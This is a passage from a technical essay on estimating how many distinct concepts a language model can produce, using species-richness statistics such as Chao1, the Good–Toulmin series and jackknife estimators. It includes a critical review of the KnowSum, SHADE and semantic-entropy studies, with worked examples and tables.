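The highest of the lower bounds would be the closest to the truth if the expected counts were known exactly, but the bounds quickly become unstable when computed from observed counts. The figure of 438 depends on five concepts having appeared exactly six times. If one of the common concepts had also appeared six times, the estimate would have been 379. With only four concepts at six appearances, the calculation would have had no valid solution.

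Mao and Lindsay found a similar spread among estimates from data on gene activity. Their sample of 2,586 short sequences came from 1,825 different genes, of which 1,434 were seen once and 253 twice. Dividing by coverage gave a total of about 4,100 genes, Chao1 about 5,900 and Chao–Lee about 10,000. Another published estimator gave a negative number. Mao and Lindsay chose 7,392, which came from a smoothed version of the second lower bound.

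In simulations, *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) compared Chao1 with methods designed to get closer to the true total. Each population mixed classes seen an average of 10, 1 and 0.1 times. The program preseq had the median estimate closest to the truth, but its largest estimates were in the hundreds of millions. A maximum likelihood method did worse, and in one setting even its median estimate was about 1.3 billion. Chao1 had by far the smallest root-mean-square error, despite its downward bias. For most catalogues of model outputs, I expect Chao1's stability to be worth that bias, provided the estimate is reported as a minimum.

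### Why no sample gives a maximum

Suppose the sampler behind the invented sample has 307 concepts, and one of the 107 unseen concepts has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If a million other concepts replaced it and shared its probability equally, at 1 in 100 billion each, the missing mass would stay the same. The chance of obtaining the 1,000 observed draws would also stay the same, because it depends only on the probabilities of the concepts that appeared. But richness would rise from 307 to 1,000,306. A trillion replacements would fit the data just as well.

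Mao and Lindsay proved that if a method always reports a finite upper limit, there are populations for which its interval almost never contains the true total. A method whose 95% upper limit is valid for every population must therefore often report an infinite limit. For a population of 307 concepts of which a typical sample contains 200, their formula implies that such a method reports an infinite limit in at least about 70% of samples. They also quote I. J. Good, who doubted that anyone could usually estimate more than a lower bound, because there is nearly always a good chance that very many extremely rare species exist.

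More elaborate methods face the same ambiguity. Valiant and Valiant (2017), in *Estimating the Unseen*, search for a distribution of probabilities that would plausibly produce the observed frequency counts. In their example, ten draws are all different. A population of 10,000 equally likely items would produce this result more than 99% of the time, and so would one of 100,000. Their algorithm chooses the plausible distribution with the fewest items, following Occam's razor. This convention is reasonable, but the resulting estimate is again the low end of a range with no upper limit.

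Assuming that every concept has at least some minimum probability gives an upper limit, but the data don't supply that minimum. If it is 1 in 10,000, the estimated missing mass of 8% has room for at most 800 unseen concepts, so the invented sampler would have at most about 1,000 concepts in total. Using the upper end of Esty's interval, 10.3%, raises that total to 1,230. If the minimum is 1 in a million, the 8% has room for up to 80,000 unseen concepts.

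Wu and Yang (2015) showed in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen* that if no concept has a probability below $1/k$, estimating richness to within a fixed fraction of $k$ requires a sample of the order of $k/\log k$. Using the number of distinct concepts observed as the estimate requires a sample of the order of $k$. The saving is modest, since the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14. With samples much smaller than $k/\log k$, no estimator is reliable for every distribution that meets the assumption. Valiant and Valiant need the same minimum probability for their guarantee on the number of items.

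### A probability floor for language models

The assumption of a minimum probability fails badly for language models. The *softmax*, the formula that turns scores into token probabilities, never gives exactly zero for a finite score. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a model sampling without excluding any tokens therefore gives a positive probability to every finite text that the generation rules permit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per text, there are about $10^{470}$ such texts.

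The *output support*, the set of outputs with a probability above zero, then includes every concept that anyone could express in 100 tokens. A model with random weights has the same support as a trained one if they share a vocabulary and a length limit. Literal richness, the number of concepts in the support, is therefore finite but useless for describing a model, because it depends only on the vocabulary and the length limit.

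A usable definition needs a *probability floor*, $\varepsilon$. Richness above the floor is the number of concepts that the sampler produces with at least that probability:

$$S_\varepsilon = \#\{i : p_i \ge \varepsilon\}.$$

This number can never exceed $1/\varepsilon$. The floor must apply to concepts, not individual texts. If every token in a 100-token answer had a probability of 50%, the whole answer would have a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$, even if it expressed the model's most common concept. A concept's probability is the sum over all the texts that express it, so it depends on the merging rule.

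The choice of floor can change the comparison between samplers completely. The three samplers from the first section all have a missing mass of 5%, but their numbers of unseen concepts above the floor are very different:

| Floor | Sampler A | Sampler B | Sampler C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 50 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 50 | 50,000 | 50 million |

Wu and colleagues use a floor of this kind to define which problems a model can solve at all. They count a problem as accessible if the total probability of all correct answers to it is above $\varepsilon$. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, which model could solve more depended on how rare a success could be and still count. With one attempt per puzzle, the trained model solved 28% and the original model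 4%, but with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the original solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

Chao1 does not estimate the number of concepts above a chosen probability floor. In a language model, probabilities presumably taper off without a gap, so concepts below the floor also appear as singletons and raise the estimate. For sampler B, the bias-corrected formula gives a total of 1,425, although at most about 150 of its concepts have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more. Theorems that assume a minimum probability do not solve this problem either, because they require that no concepts exist below the floor.

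A larger sample is more dependable. At most 1,000 concepts can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, and about 9,900 independent draws will include all of them with at least 95% probability. The researcher can then count the concepts whose observed frequency is clearly above this floor, and only those close to it remain in doubt. The number of draws needed grows a little faster than $1/\varepsilon$ as the floor $\varepsilon$ falls, so a floor of 1 in a million would take about 17 million draws.

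### Estimating from ten answers

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, apply richness estimators to far smaller samples of ten answers per question. They wanted to detect questions a model is likely to get wrong, and a model that gives answers with many different meanings is probably unsure. Here the sampler is a model together with one question, and each concept is a meaning. They sampled answers at temperature 1, grouped those that imply each other, and estimated how many meanings the model could give, including those absent from the ten answers.

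They tested five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Phi-3.5. The questions came from four datasets. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 contain general questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical ones. The team made the fourth, POTATO, whose 131 questions each have several correct answers. A question asking for a piece by Beethoven, for example, has hundreds.

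The *hybrid estimator* starts by dividing the number of observed meanings by the sample's estimated coverage. For $k$ meanings in $n$ answers, with $f_1$ meanings seen only once, this gives $kn/(n-f_1)$. In small samples, this formula can fail in two ways. It adds no unseen meanings when $f_1$ is zero, and it divides by zero when all the answers differ. The estimator therefore also uses $U_{EigV}$, which is computed from a network linking each pair of answers according to how strongly they imply each other. $U_{EigV}$ is in effect a soft count of groups, in which a fully separate group adds one and partial overlap between groups reduces the total. The estimator takes the larger of the two figures, or $U_{EigV}$ alone if every answer is different.

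Under that last rule, a sample in which every answer has a different meaning gets no upward correction, even though it shows the strongest sign of unseen meanings. If ten answers contain nine different meanings, the Good–Turing part gives $9 \times 10/2 = 45$. If they contain ten, the estimator relies on $U_{EigV}$, which can never exceed the number of answers, so the result is at most 10.

The main test concerned *semantic entropy*, $-\sum p \log p$ over the meanings, which is higher when a model spreads its answers over more meanings and spreads them more evenly. Using raw frequencies makes it too low, because unseen meanings contribute nothing. McCabe and colleagues compared three versions, each computed from ten answers, with a reference value computed from 100 answers and the model's own probabilities. Each cell gives the mean squared error with raw frequencies, then with a Good–Turing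 correction, then with the hybrid estimator:

| Dataset | Gemma-2 | Gemma-3 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral-v0.3 | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.46, 0.39, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.68, 0.56, 0.45 | 0.59, 0.46, 0.39 | 0.61, 0.47, 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.68, 0.51, 0.43 | 0.18, 0.15, 0.12 | 0.78, 0.60, 0.50 | 1.37, 0.86, 0.68 | 1.43, 0.91, 0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.39, 0.30, 0.27 | 0.35, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.62, 0.51, 0.42 | 1.71, 0.94, 0.71 | 1.91, 1.58, 0.73 |
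| BioASQ | 1.64, 0.96, 0.78 | 1.79, 1.10, 0.69 | 1.68, 1.06, 0.80 | 2.04, 1.31, 0.73 | 1.82, 0.99, 0.83 |

The hybrid estimator had the smallest error in all twenty cases, cutting the raw error by about 31% to 64%. The remaining error is considerable. A squared error of 0.73 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.85, while ten answers that all differ have a raw entropy of only 2.3 in natural logarithms. The correction can also overshoot. On three POTATO questions, Gemma-3 happened to give a very rare second meaning within its first ten answers, and the estimated entropy was about ten times too high.

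These results do not show that the estimated *number* of meanings is accurate. A meaning with a probability of one in a million adds almost nothing to entropy but as much to richness as any other meaning. In a separate comparison of eleven ways to detect wrong answers, the hybrid count and $U_{EigV}$ were both among the best. The plain Good–Turing count ranked no better than a count of the observed meanings, which suggests that the network contributed most of the gain.

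The paper also defines "sample coverage" as $k/|S|$, the share of all meanings that the sample contains, but estimates it with $1 - f_1/n$. That formula estimates Good's quantity, the share of *probability* that the sampled meanings account for. In general, the two shares are equal only when all meanings are equally likely. For sampler B, the sample contains 0.4% of the meanings, which account for 95% of the probability. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies species estimators to automated software testing, calls the first share "species coverage" and the second "sample coverage". *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), a later paper on entropy, uses Good's definition. It also applies Wu and Yang's rate to samples of ten and concludes that the number of categories cannot be estimated reliably when it exceeds about 35. This limit is a rule of thumb because the rate ignores constant factors, but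 some POTATO questions have well over 35 correct answers.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, developed a successor called SHADE. It estimates the missing mass from both singletons and doubletons:

$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n} - \frac{2.08\,f_1 - 4.1\,f_2}{n^{1.7}}.$$

Dividing the number of observed meanings by $1-\hat M$ gives 20 when ten answers contain nine different meanings and 24 when they contain ten, so the sudden drop disappears. SHADE then combines this figure with another soft count, $T$, from a network of answers. When coverage is high, it averages the two, weighted by coverage, which simplifies to $k + \hat M T$. When coverage is low, it uses a smooth version of the larger of the two. Finally, it adds $(k-1)/(2n)$, a standard entropy correction applied here to a count, which is always less than one half.

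To test SHADE, Pan and colleagues collected 100 answers per question from four models on five datasets and tried to predict the number of meanings in all 100 from a smaller subsample. The average errors, in numbers of meanings, were:

| Answers used | Observed count | Good–Turing | Hybrid | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 3.52 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
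| 25 | 2.66 | 2.50 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.14 |

SHADE had the smallest error at every sample size, but with ten answers its error was only 0.05 lower than the hybrid's. A more accurate count did not always detect wrong answers better. SHADE detected them best with five answers, but with ten, the entropy of the raw frequencies did slightly better. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a more recent paper on detecting false answers, still includes the Good–Turing and hybrid corrections among its measures.

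The test compares each estimate with the number of meanings found in 100 answers, but 100 answers can miss meanings too. An estimator that correctly allowed for the missed meanings would score worse. The test therefore measures how well five or ten answers predict the number of meanings found in 100, which is a forecast for a further sample of known size, not an estimate of richness.

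## New concepts to expect from more samples, and the KnowSum study

Forecasting how many new concepts a further sample will contain is easier than estimating richness. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that the forecast needs no assumption about a minimum probability, because concepts too improbable to appear in the first sample will mostly be missing from the next one too. For the invented sample, another 1,000 draws should add about 60 concepts to the 200 in the catalogue. Forecasts get worse as the further sample grows, and no method is reliable for every sampler once the extrapolation factor $t$ is large compared with $\log n$, which is about 7 for 1,000 draws. KnowSum, the method Li and colleagues used to estimate how many theorems and diseases language models can name, extrapolates to $t = 100$.

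### The Good–Toulmin series

I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published the basic formula in 1956. It is an alternating sum of the frequency counts:

$$\hat U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - t^4 f_4 + \cdots$$

For a further sample as large as the first, $t = 1$, so every power of $t$ equals 1. Corbet's butterfly counts then give an estimate of $118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \cdots = 75$ new species in another two years of trapping.

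To derive the formula, let $\lambda_i = np_i$ be the average number of times concept $i$ appears in $n$ draws, and treat its actual count as a Poisson variable. The concept is absent from the first sample with probability $e^{-\lambda_i}$ and present in the further sample with probability $1 - e^{-t\lambda_i}$. The expected number of new concepts is therefore

$$\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\left(1 - e^{-t\lambda_i}\right) = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\left(t\lambda_i - \frac{t^2\lambda_i^2}{2!} + \frac{t^3\lambda_i^3}{3!} - \cdots\right).$$

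The expected number of concepts seen exactly $r$ times is $\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\lambda_i^r/r!$, so each term on the right is $t^r$ times one of these expected counts, with alternating signs. Replacing the expected counts with the observed ones gives the formula, which doesn't depend on the unknown $\lambda_i$.

The case $t = 1$ shows more concretely why the signs alternate. Suppose a concept appears twice in the two samples together. Each appearance is equally likely to fall in either sample, so the probability that both fall in the second, making the concept new there, is 1/4. The concept appears once in the first sample with probability 1/2, adding 1 to the sum, and twice with probability 1/4, subtracting 1. Its average contribution is therefore $1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4$, which equals the probability that it is new. This equality holds for any number of appearances.

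This argument requires the two samples to be alike, but it doesn't require different concepts to be independent of each other. Efron and Thisted call the first condition crucial and note that most of their calculations don't need the second. An answer that lists twenty theorems therefore doesn't bias the forecast if each theorem counts at most once per answer, but it can make the forecast less precise. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) studies draws that arrive in sets like this. If the size of the sets is bounded, estimators that are weighted sums of the frequency counts keep the same rate of error. Repeats within a set carry no information about when new items appear, so a researcher can drop them.

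For the invented sample at $t = 1$, the first six terms sum to $80 - 30 + 16 - 10 + 7 - 5 = 58$. Each of the 52 more common concepts adds one if its count is odd and subtracts one if it is even, so these should roughly cancel. Eriksson estimates the variance of the forecast error as $\hat U(t) + \sum_r t^{2r} f_r$, which is $58 + 200 = 258$ here and gives a 95% interval of $58 \pm 31$. For half as many further draws, the forecast is $34 \pm 15$. Eriksson also proves that for $t \le 1$ the worst-case mean squared error is within a factor of two of the best possible, which leaves little room for improvement in this range.

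### Why forecasts beyond a doubling need smoothing

The formula breaks down when $t$ exceeds 1, because the powers of $t$ then grow instead of shrinking. For the invented sample at $t = 2$, the first six terms are

$$160 - 120 + 128 - 160 + 224 - 320,$$

and the running totals are 160, 40, 168, 8, 232 and −88. The common concepts make matters far worse. A concept seen 14 times subtracts 16,384 from the forecast, and one more sighting would make it add 32,768 instead. Yet 2,000 further draws cannot produce more than 2,000 new concepts. The estimate is still correct on average in the Poisson version of the problem, but its variance makes it useless.

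Stopping after a fixed number of terms does not solve this, since the running totals depend so much on where one stops. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that for any stopping point there is a distribution for which the relative error stays large, however large the sample. But successive totals tend to err in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels much of the error. Good and Toulmin had suggested Euler's transformation, a standard technique for making alternating series settle down. Efron and Thisted showed that it amounts to averaging the running totals with binomial weights:

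$$\hat U_k(t) = \sum_{r=1}^{k} -(-t)^r\; P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge r\right) f_r.$$

Here $\text{Bin}(k, q)$ is the number of successes in $k$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $q$. The estimator ignores concepts seen more than $k$ times. With $k = 6$ and $t = 2$, the multipliers become much smaller:

| Times seen | Number of concepts | Multiplier without smoothing | Multiplier with smoothing |
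|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 30 | −4 | −2.60 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 10 | −16 | −1.60 |
| 5 | 7 | 32 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 5 | −64 | −0.09 |

The forecast for another 2,000 draws is now about 97 new concepts. For another 1,000, the smoothed formula with $k = 6$ gives 59.8, close to the 58 from the original series.

Choosing $k$ means balancing random error against bias, as Efron and Thisted found when they estimated how many new words would appear in ten times as much new Shakespeare. With $k = 9$, they estimated 45,188 new words with a standard error of 3,994. With $k = 19$, they estimated 53,867 with a standard error of 702,566. The smaller standard error is misleading because it leaves out the bias from smoothing. Depending on how word frequencies are distributed, the $k = 9$ estimate could on average be anywhere from about 134,000 too low to 10,000 too high. At $t = 1$,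 the corresponding range was only 62 too low to 8 too high.

Efron and Thisted also fitted a version of Fisher's model to the same counts. It fit them extremely well and predicted 11,483 new words at $t = 1$, close to the 11,430 from the original series. At $t = 10$ it predicted 57,704, and its forecast grows without limit as $t$ rises. A model that fits the observed counts well can therefore still differ from other estimates at larger $t$.

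*UCS* (2026) uses the smoothed estimator, with further safeguards, to assess sets of examples for language model prompts. It limits the influence of high counts, adds an offset to counter unstable extrapolation, and replaces negative estimates with zero.

### The limit near log n

Orlitsky and colleagues gave the first proof that smoothing works beyond $t = 1$. They divide the error by $nt$, the number of further draws, and consider the worst possible distribution. With a suitable $k$, the mean squared error is then at most on the order of $n^{-1/t}$. They also prove that no estimator can do better than $n^{-c/t}$ for some constant $c$. The error therefore approaches zero in large samples only if $t$ grows more slowly than $\log n$.

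Forecasts can't work much further ahead because richness is hard to estimate. Suppose every concept has a probability of at least 1 in $K$. A further sample of a few times $K$ draws would reveal nearly all of them, so adding a forecast of the number of new concepts in that sample to the number already seen would give an estimate of the richness. But by Wu and Yang's result, described in the previous section, estimating richness takes an initial sample of the order of $K/\log K$. A further sample of the order of $K$ is larger than that by a factor of about $\log K$. If forecasts worked for much larger factors, a smaller initial sample would be enough to estimate richness, which would contradict their result.

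Hao and Li (2020), in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity*, extended the limit to new concepts that appear at least $\mu$ times in the further sample. The limit falls to about $(\log n)/\mu$, so concepts that will appear twice or more are harder to forecast. Both results leave constant factors unspecified, so $\log n$ gives only the rough scale of the limit.

The smoothing parameter $k$ must also grow with the sample size. Orlitsky and colleagues recommend $k = \lceil \tfrac12 \log_2 (nt^2/(t-1)) \rceil$, which gives 6 for the invented sample at $t = 2$. Eriksson proves that an estimator whose multipliers depend on $t$ but not on the sample size has a worst-case error of the same order as always predicting zero. The only exception is the original Good–Toulmin series, which is useless for large $t$.

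Language models repeat themselves so much that an error measured against the number of draws is not very informative. A bound in the proof by Orlitsky and colleagues is more useful here because it compares the bias with the number of *concepts*. The bias is at most $(t/(t+1))^k$ times the expected number of concepts in both samples together. With $k = 8$, this factor is 0.4% at $t = 1$, 10% at $t = 3$, 47% at $t = 10$ and 92% at $t = 100$. The actual bias can be much smaller, but at $t = 100$ the bound barely limits it.

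Forecasting further ahead requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Eriksson considers a power law, in which the number of concepts with a probability above $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ for small $x$. The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the share of the catalogue seen only once, $f_1/S_{obs}$, estimates it. The forecast is then

$$S_{obs}\left((1+t)^{\alpha} - 1\right).$$

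For the invented sample, $\alpha$ is $80/200 = 0.4$. The power law would predict about 24 doubletons and 13 concepts seen three times, against the observed 30 and 16, so it describes the sample roughly. Up to about $t = 3$ its forecasts are fairly close to the smoothed ones, but then they separate:

| Extrapolation factor $t$ | New concepts, smoothed with $k = 6$ | New concepts, power law |
|---|---|---|
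| 1 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 | 121 | 148 |
| 10 | 186 | 322 |
| 100 | 231 | 1,067 |
| No limit | 237 | infinite |

### How KnowSum works

Li and colleagues' method, KnowSum, applies the Efron–Thisted formula to language models under the name "smoothed Good–Turing". The first four of its five steps (generation, verification, clustering and prevalence estimation) turn a model's answers into frequency counts, much as the first section described. The fifth, unseen estimation, forecasts how many new items would appear in $t$ times as many further queries and adds that number to the count of items already seen.

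For mathematics, the prompt was to name twenty theorems, with rare ones encouraged, and the plan was to run 30,000 queries per model. For medicine, the prompt was to name fifty diseases with their identifiers in the Human Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue of diseases, and the plan was to run 3,000 queries. A theorem was valid if Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki had a page for it, and names that led to the same page counted as one theorem. Disease names had to match an entry or synonym in the ontology, with some allowance for spelling.

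Each field had two standards of validity. In mathematics, the strict standard accepted only names containing the word "theorem", and the broad one also accepted lemmas, laws, conjectures and similar items. In medicine, the strict standard accepted only diseases of particular parts of the body, which the ontology calls anatomical. Checking names against reference sources also limits how many can be counted, a limit that most catalogues of model output lack. The sources contain 24,762 mathematical items, of which 2,558 have "theorem" in the name, and 11,872 diseases, of which 6,036 are anatomical.

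Li and colleagues set $t = 100$ and chose $k$ from 6, 8 and 10 by testing how well each predicted held-out answers. The nine models date from 2023 to early 2025. Each cell gives the number of items seen and then the estimated total:

| Model | Theorems only | All mathematical items | Anatomical diseases | All diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 / 1,189 | 974 / 2,410 | 277 / 732 | 589 / 1,096 |
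| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 / 1,064 | 1,266 / 1,703 | 268 / 278 | 523 / 706 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 1,432 / 1,706 | 2,289 / 2,645 | 875 / 3,372 | 1,777 / 7,564 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 1,035 / 1,331 | 1,717 / 2,640 | 780 / 1,375 | 1,374 / 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 / 1,194 | 1,313 / 2,481 | 489 / 1,723 | 859 / 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 / 1,162 | 663 / 1,385 | 426 / 521 | 763 / 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 / 201 | 147 / 293 | 115 / 462 | 213 / 686 |
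| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 / 241 | 162 / 203 | 86 / 334 | 193 / 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 / 515 | 122 / 478 | 139 / 143 | 298 / 306 |

Li and colleagues define the *seen knowledge ratio* as the number of concepts seen divided by the estimated total. They conclude from all their experiments that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge.

The KnowSum researchers also emphasize that models rank differently by estimated total than by observed count. ChatGPT-3.5 produced 166 more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total is 125 lower. The researchers consider this plausible because ChatGPT-4o had more training data. Gemini named more diseases than DeepSeek, 298 to 193, but DeepSeek's estimated total is more than twice as high.

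These reversals are very sensitive to small changes in the counts. The forecasts for both ChatGPT models used $k = 8$. At $t = 100$, each theorem seen three times then adds about 52 to the forecast, and each one seen four times subtracts about 65. If ChatGPT-4o had produced just one of the theorems it produced three times a fourth time, its estimated total would have fallen by about 118, nearly its entire lead over ChatGPT-3.5. This calculation is not in the paper but follows directly from its formula.

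The table contains impossible results. DeepSeek's estimated totals are 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical items of all kinds, including theorems. Gemini's are 515 and 478. Mistral's are 1,723 anatomical diseases but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. Errors this large could easily produce the smaller ranking reversals.

### Hold-out tests and the levelling-off

To test the method, Li and colleagues shuffled each model's answers, applied the estimator to one half, one third or one quarter of them, and compared its forecast with the number of new items in the rest. They repeated this 100 times for each split, and the average forecasts closely matched the actual numbers for both theorems and diseases. This is good evidence that the method works for this kind of data, but it only covers extrapolation factors up to 3.

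Orlitsky and colleagues had similar success at comparable extrapolation factors. They accurately estimated the number of different words in *Hamlet* (4,804 out of 31,999 total words) from a random 20% of the text, an extrapolation factor of 4.

KnowSum's published totals extrapolate much further. With 600,000 requested theorems, $\log n$ is about 13, and with 150,000 diseases it is about 12. In the invented sample with $k = 6$, only 121 of the 231 new concepts forecast for $t = 100$ would appear by $t = 3$, so a test up to $t = 3$ would leave nearly half of the forecast unchecked. The single extra sighting that would cut ChatGPT-4o's total by 118 would change a forecast at $t = 3$ by only about 18. A method can therefore pass the hold-out tests and still be very inaccurate at $t = 100$.

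Li and colleagues chose $t = 100$ because their estimates stopped growing noticeably at around $t = 80$. They treat the total at that point as an estimate of everything the model knows in the field. But with a fixed $k$, the formula levels off for any data. Rewriting it in terms of $w = t/(t+1)$ shows why. For the invented sample with $k = 6$, it becomes

$$80w + 50w^2 + 36w^3 + 28w^4 + 23w^5 + 20w^6.$$

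The quantity $w$ is 0.988 at $t = 80$ and 0.990 at $t = 100$, and it never exceeds 1. The forecast therefore rises from 229 to 231 between these points and cannot exceed 237, however many concepts the sampler has.

The value it approaches is an older richness estimator, the *jackknife*. The jackknife removes each draw in turn and uses the average change to correct an estimate's bias. Removing a draw shortens the catalogue by one concept if that concept is a singleton, and otherwise changes nothing. The average loss is therefore $f_1/n$, and multiplying it by $n-1$ gives a correction of almost exactly $f_1$. *Estimating Species Richness* (2011) gives the resulting first-order estimator as $S_{obs} + f_1$. *jackknife*, the documentation for a function in the statistical language R, includes the exact factors for small samples. mothur's *Jack*, from a software package for microbiology, gives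 the general formula for order $k$:

$$S_{obs} + \binom{k}{1} f_1 - \binom{k}{2} f_2 + \binom{k}{3} f_3 - \cdots$$

These are the smoothed estimator's multipliers in the limit, because $t^r P(\text{Bin}(k, 1/(t+1)) \ge r)$ approaches $\binom{k}{r}$ as $t$ grows. For the invented sample, the limiting totals are:

| $k$ | Correction to the catalogue of 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 \times 80 - 30 = 130$ | 330 |
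| 4 | $4 \times 80 - 6 \times 30 + 4 \times 16 - 10 = 194$ | 394 |
| 6 | $6 \times 80 - 15 \times 30 + 20 \times 16 - 15 \times 10 + 6 \times 7 - 5 = 237$ | 437 |

The level at which the curve flattens depends on $k$. The random error is also large. Efron and Thisted's variance formula gives a standard error of about 130 for the forecast of 231 at $t = 100$.

Sampler B from the first section shows how misleading the flat curve can be. Its 50,000 very rare concepts produce about 50 singletons in 1,000 draws. With $k = 6$, these singletons add only about 290 concepts to the forecast for $t = 100$, but another 100,000 draws would reveal about 4,760 of the rare concepts. Raising $k$ to 10 increases the contribution to about 470, and it can't exceed 500 however large $t$ is.

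### Retrieval, question answering and diversity

Two other experiments used KnowSum to count biomedical keywords. In the retrieval experiment, each model wrote search queries for 340 medical questions. If a search found a document that experts had marked as relevant, the model received credit for all the keywords attached to that document. In the question-answering experiment, each model was given the relevant text and received credit for all the keywords attached to a question's documents if it answered correctly.

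The choice of question is random here, so the estimates are for how many keywords a model would be credited with on 34,000 further questions of the same kind. They don't measure how many biomedical concepts the model knows.

In retrieval, DeepSeek had the most observed keywords, 2,260, and the best score on a standard measure of retrieval accuracy. ChatGPT-3.5 had 2,190 observed keywords but the highest estimated total, including unseen ones, at 10,367, compared with 7,750 for DeepSeek.

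In question answering, the ratio of seen to total keywords ranged from 0.10 to 0.15. These ratios are close to what the formula would produce if every keyword had appeared exactly once. At $t = 100$, the estimated total would then be 6.80 times the number seen for $k = 6$, 8.65 times for $k = 8$ and 10.47 times for $k = 10$, giving ratios of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10. The last column shows the reported keyword counts multiplied by these factors, using the $k$ listed for each model in the appendix. Li and colleagues do not report these figures.

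| Model | $k$ | Keywords seen | Reported total | Total if every keyword appeared once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 8 | 2,351 | 19,965 | 20,340 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 8 | 1,850 | 15,733 | 16,006 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 8 | 1,928 | 14,270 | 16,680 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 8 | 1,653 | 14,199 | 14,301 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 630 | 6,596 | 6,597 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 1,585 | 10,710 | 10,771 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 2,023 | 17,230 | 17,502 |
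| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 2,290 | 19,744 | 19,812 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 2,222 | 14,898 | 15,100 |

Eight of the nine reported totals are within 2% of the last column. Apart from Llama 70B's, the estimates are roughly the keyword counts multiplied by a number that depends on $k$, so a difference in $k$ alone can change the ranking. Gemini had more keywords than Claude but has a lower estimated total, because its $k$ was 6 and Claude's was 8. If Gemini's $k$ had been 8 and nearly all its keywords had appeared once, its total would have been about 19,000.

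For the diversity task, Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to describe an application of language models, and 1,000 times to describe a job that a language model might dream of. There was nothing to verify, and answers with sufficiently similar meanings counted as one. Each cell again gives the number seen and the estimated total:

| Model | Applications | Dream jobs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 165 / 714 | 409 / 1,680 |
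| ChatGPT-3.5 | 322 / 1,339 | 131 / 560 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 437 / 1,918 | 344 / 1,487 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 428 / 1,926 | 770 / 3,386 |
| Mistral 7B | 658 / 3,155 | 233 / 1,093 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 421 / 1,840 | 507 / 2,094 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 696 / 3,013 | 133 / 543 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 / 48 | 7 / 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21 / 37 | 3 / 10 |

Apart from DeepSeek and Gemini, which gave very few different answers, the ratios are all between 0.21 and 0.24. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that language models commonly express only a modest part of their potential. But the ratio depends heavily on the estimator. If the frequency counts follow a power law and about 73% of the concepts in the catalogue are singletons, the smoothed formula with $k = 6$ gives a ratio of 0.23 at $t = 100$, while the power-law forecast for the same sample gives about 0.03.

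### Why a small Llama model outscored Claude and DeepSeek

The 3-billion-parameter Llama model has an estimated total of 1,331 theorems, against 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 241 for DeepSeek-V3, which are both much more capable. Claude seems to have given fewer usable answers than the others. Its most common theorems each appear about 5,000 times and make up about 5.4% of its valid items. A theorem that appears in every list of twenty makes up about 5%, so Claude probably gave about 5,000 usable answers instead of 30,000. The disease counts similarly suggest about 1,090 usable answers instead of 3,000. Since $t$ is a multiple of the original sample size, Claude's theorem total also applies to a much smaller further sample than the totals for models with 30,000 answers.

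This can't be the main explanation, because DeepSeek and Gemini have low totals too, and their most common theorems appear about 30,000 times. The more important difference is how much the models repeat themselves. The appendix lists each model's eight most common items with their counts and shares, from which one can calculate the number of valid items and the combined share of the top eight:

| Model | Valid mathematical items | Share of the eight most common | Different items seen |
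|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 536,000 | 40% | 974 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 545,000 | 35% | 1,266 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 488,000 | 24% | 2,289 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 429,000 | 27% | 1,717 |
| Mistral 7B | 17,000 | 22% | 1,313 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95,000 | 34% | 663 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92,000 | 42% | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 570,000 | 40% | 162 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 461,000 | 51% | 122 |
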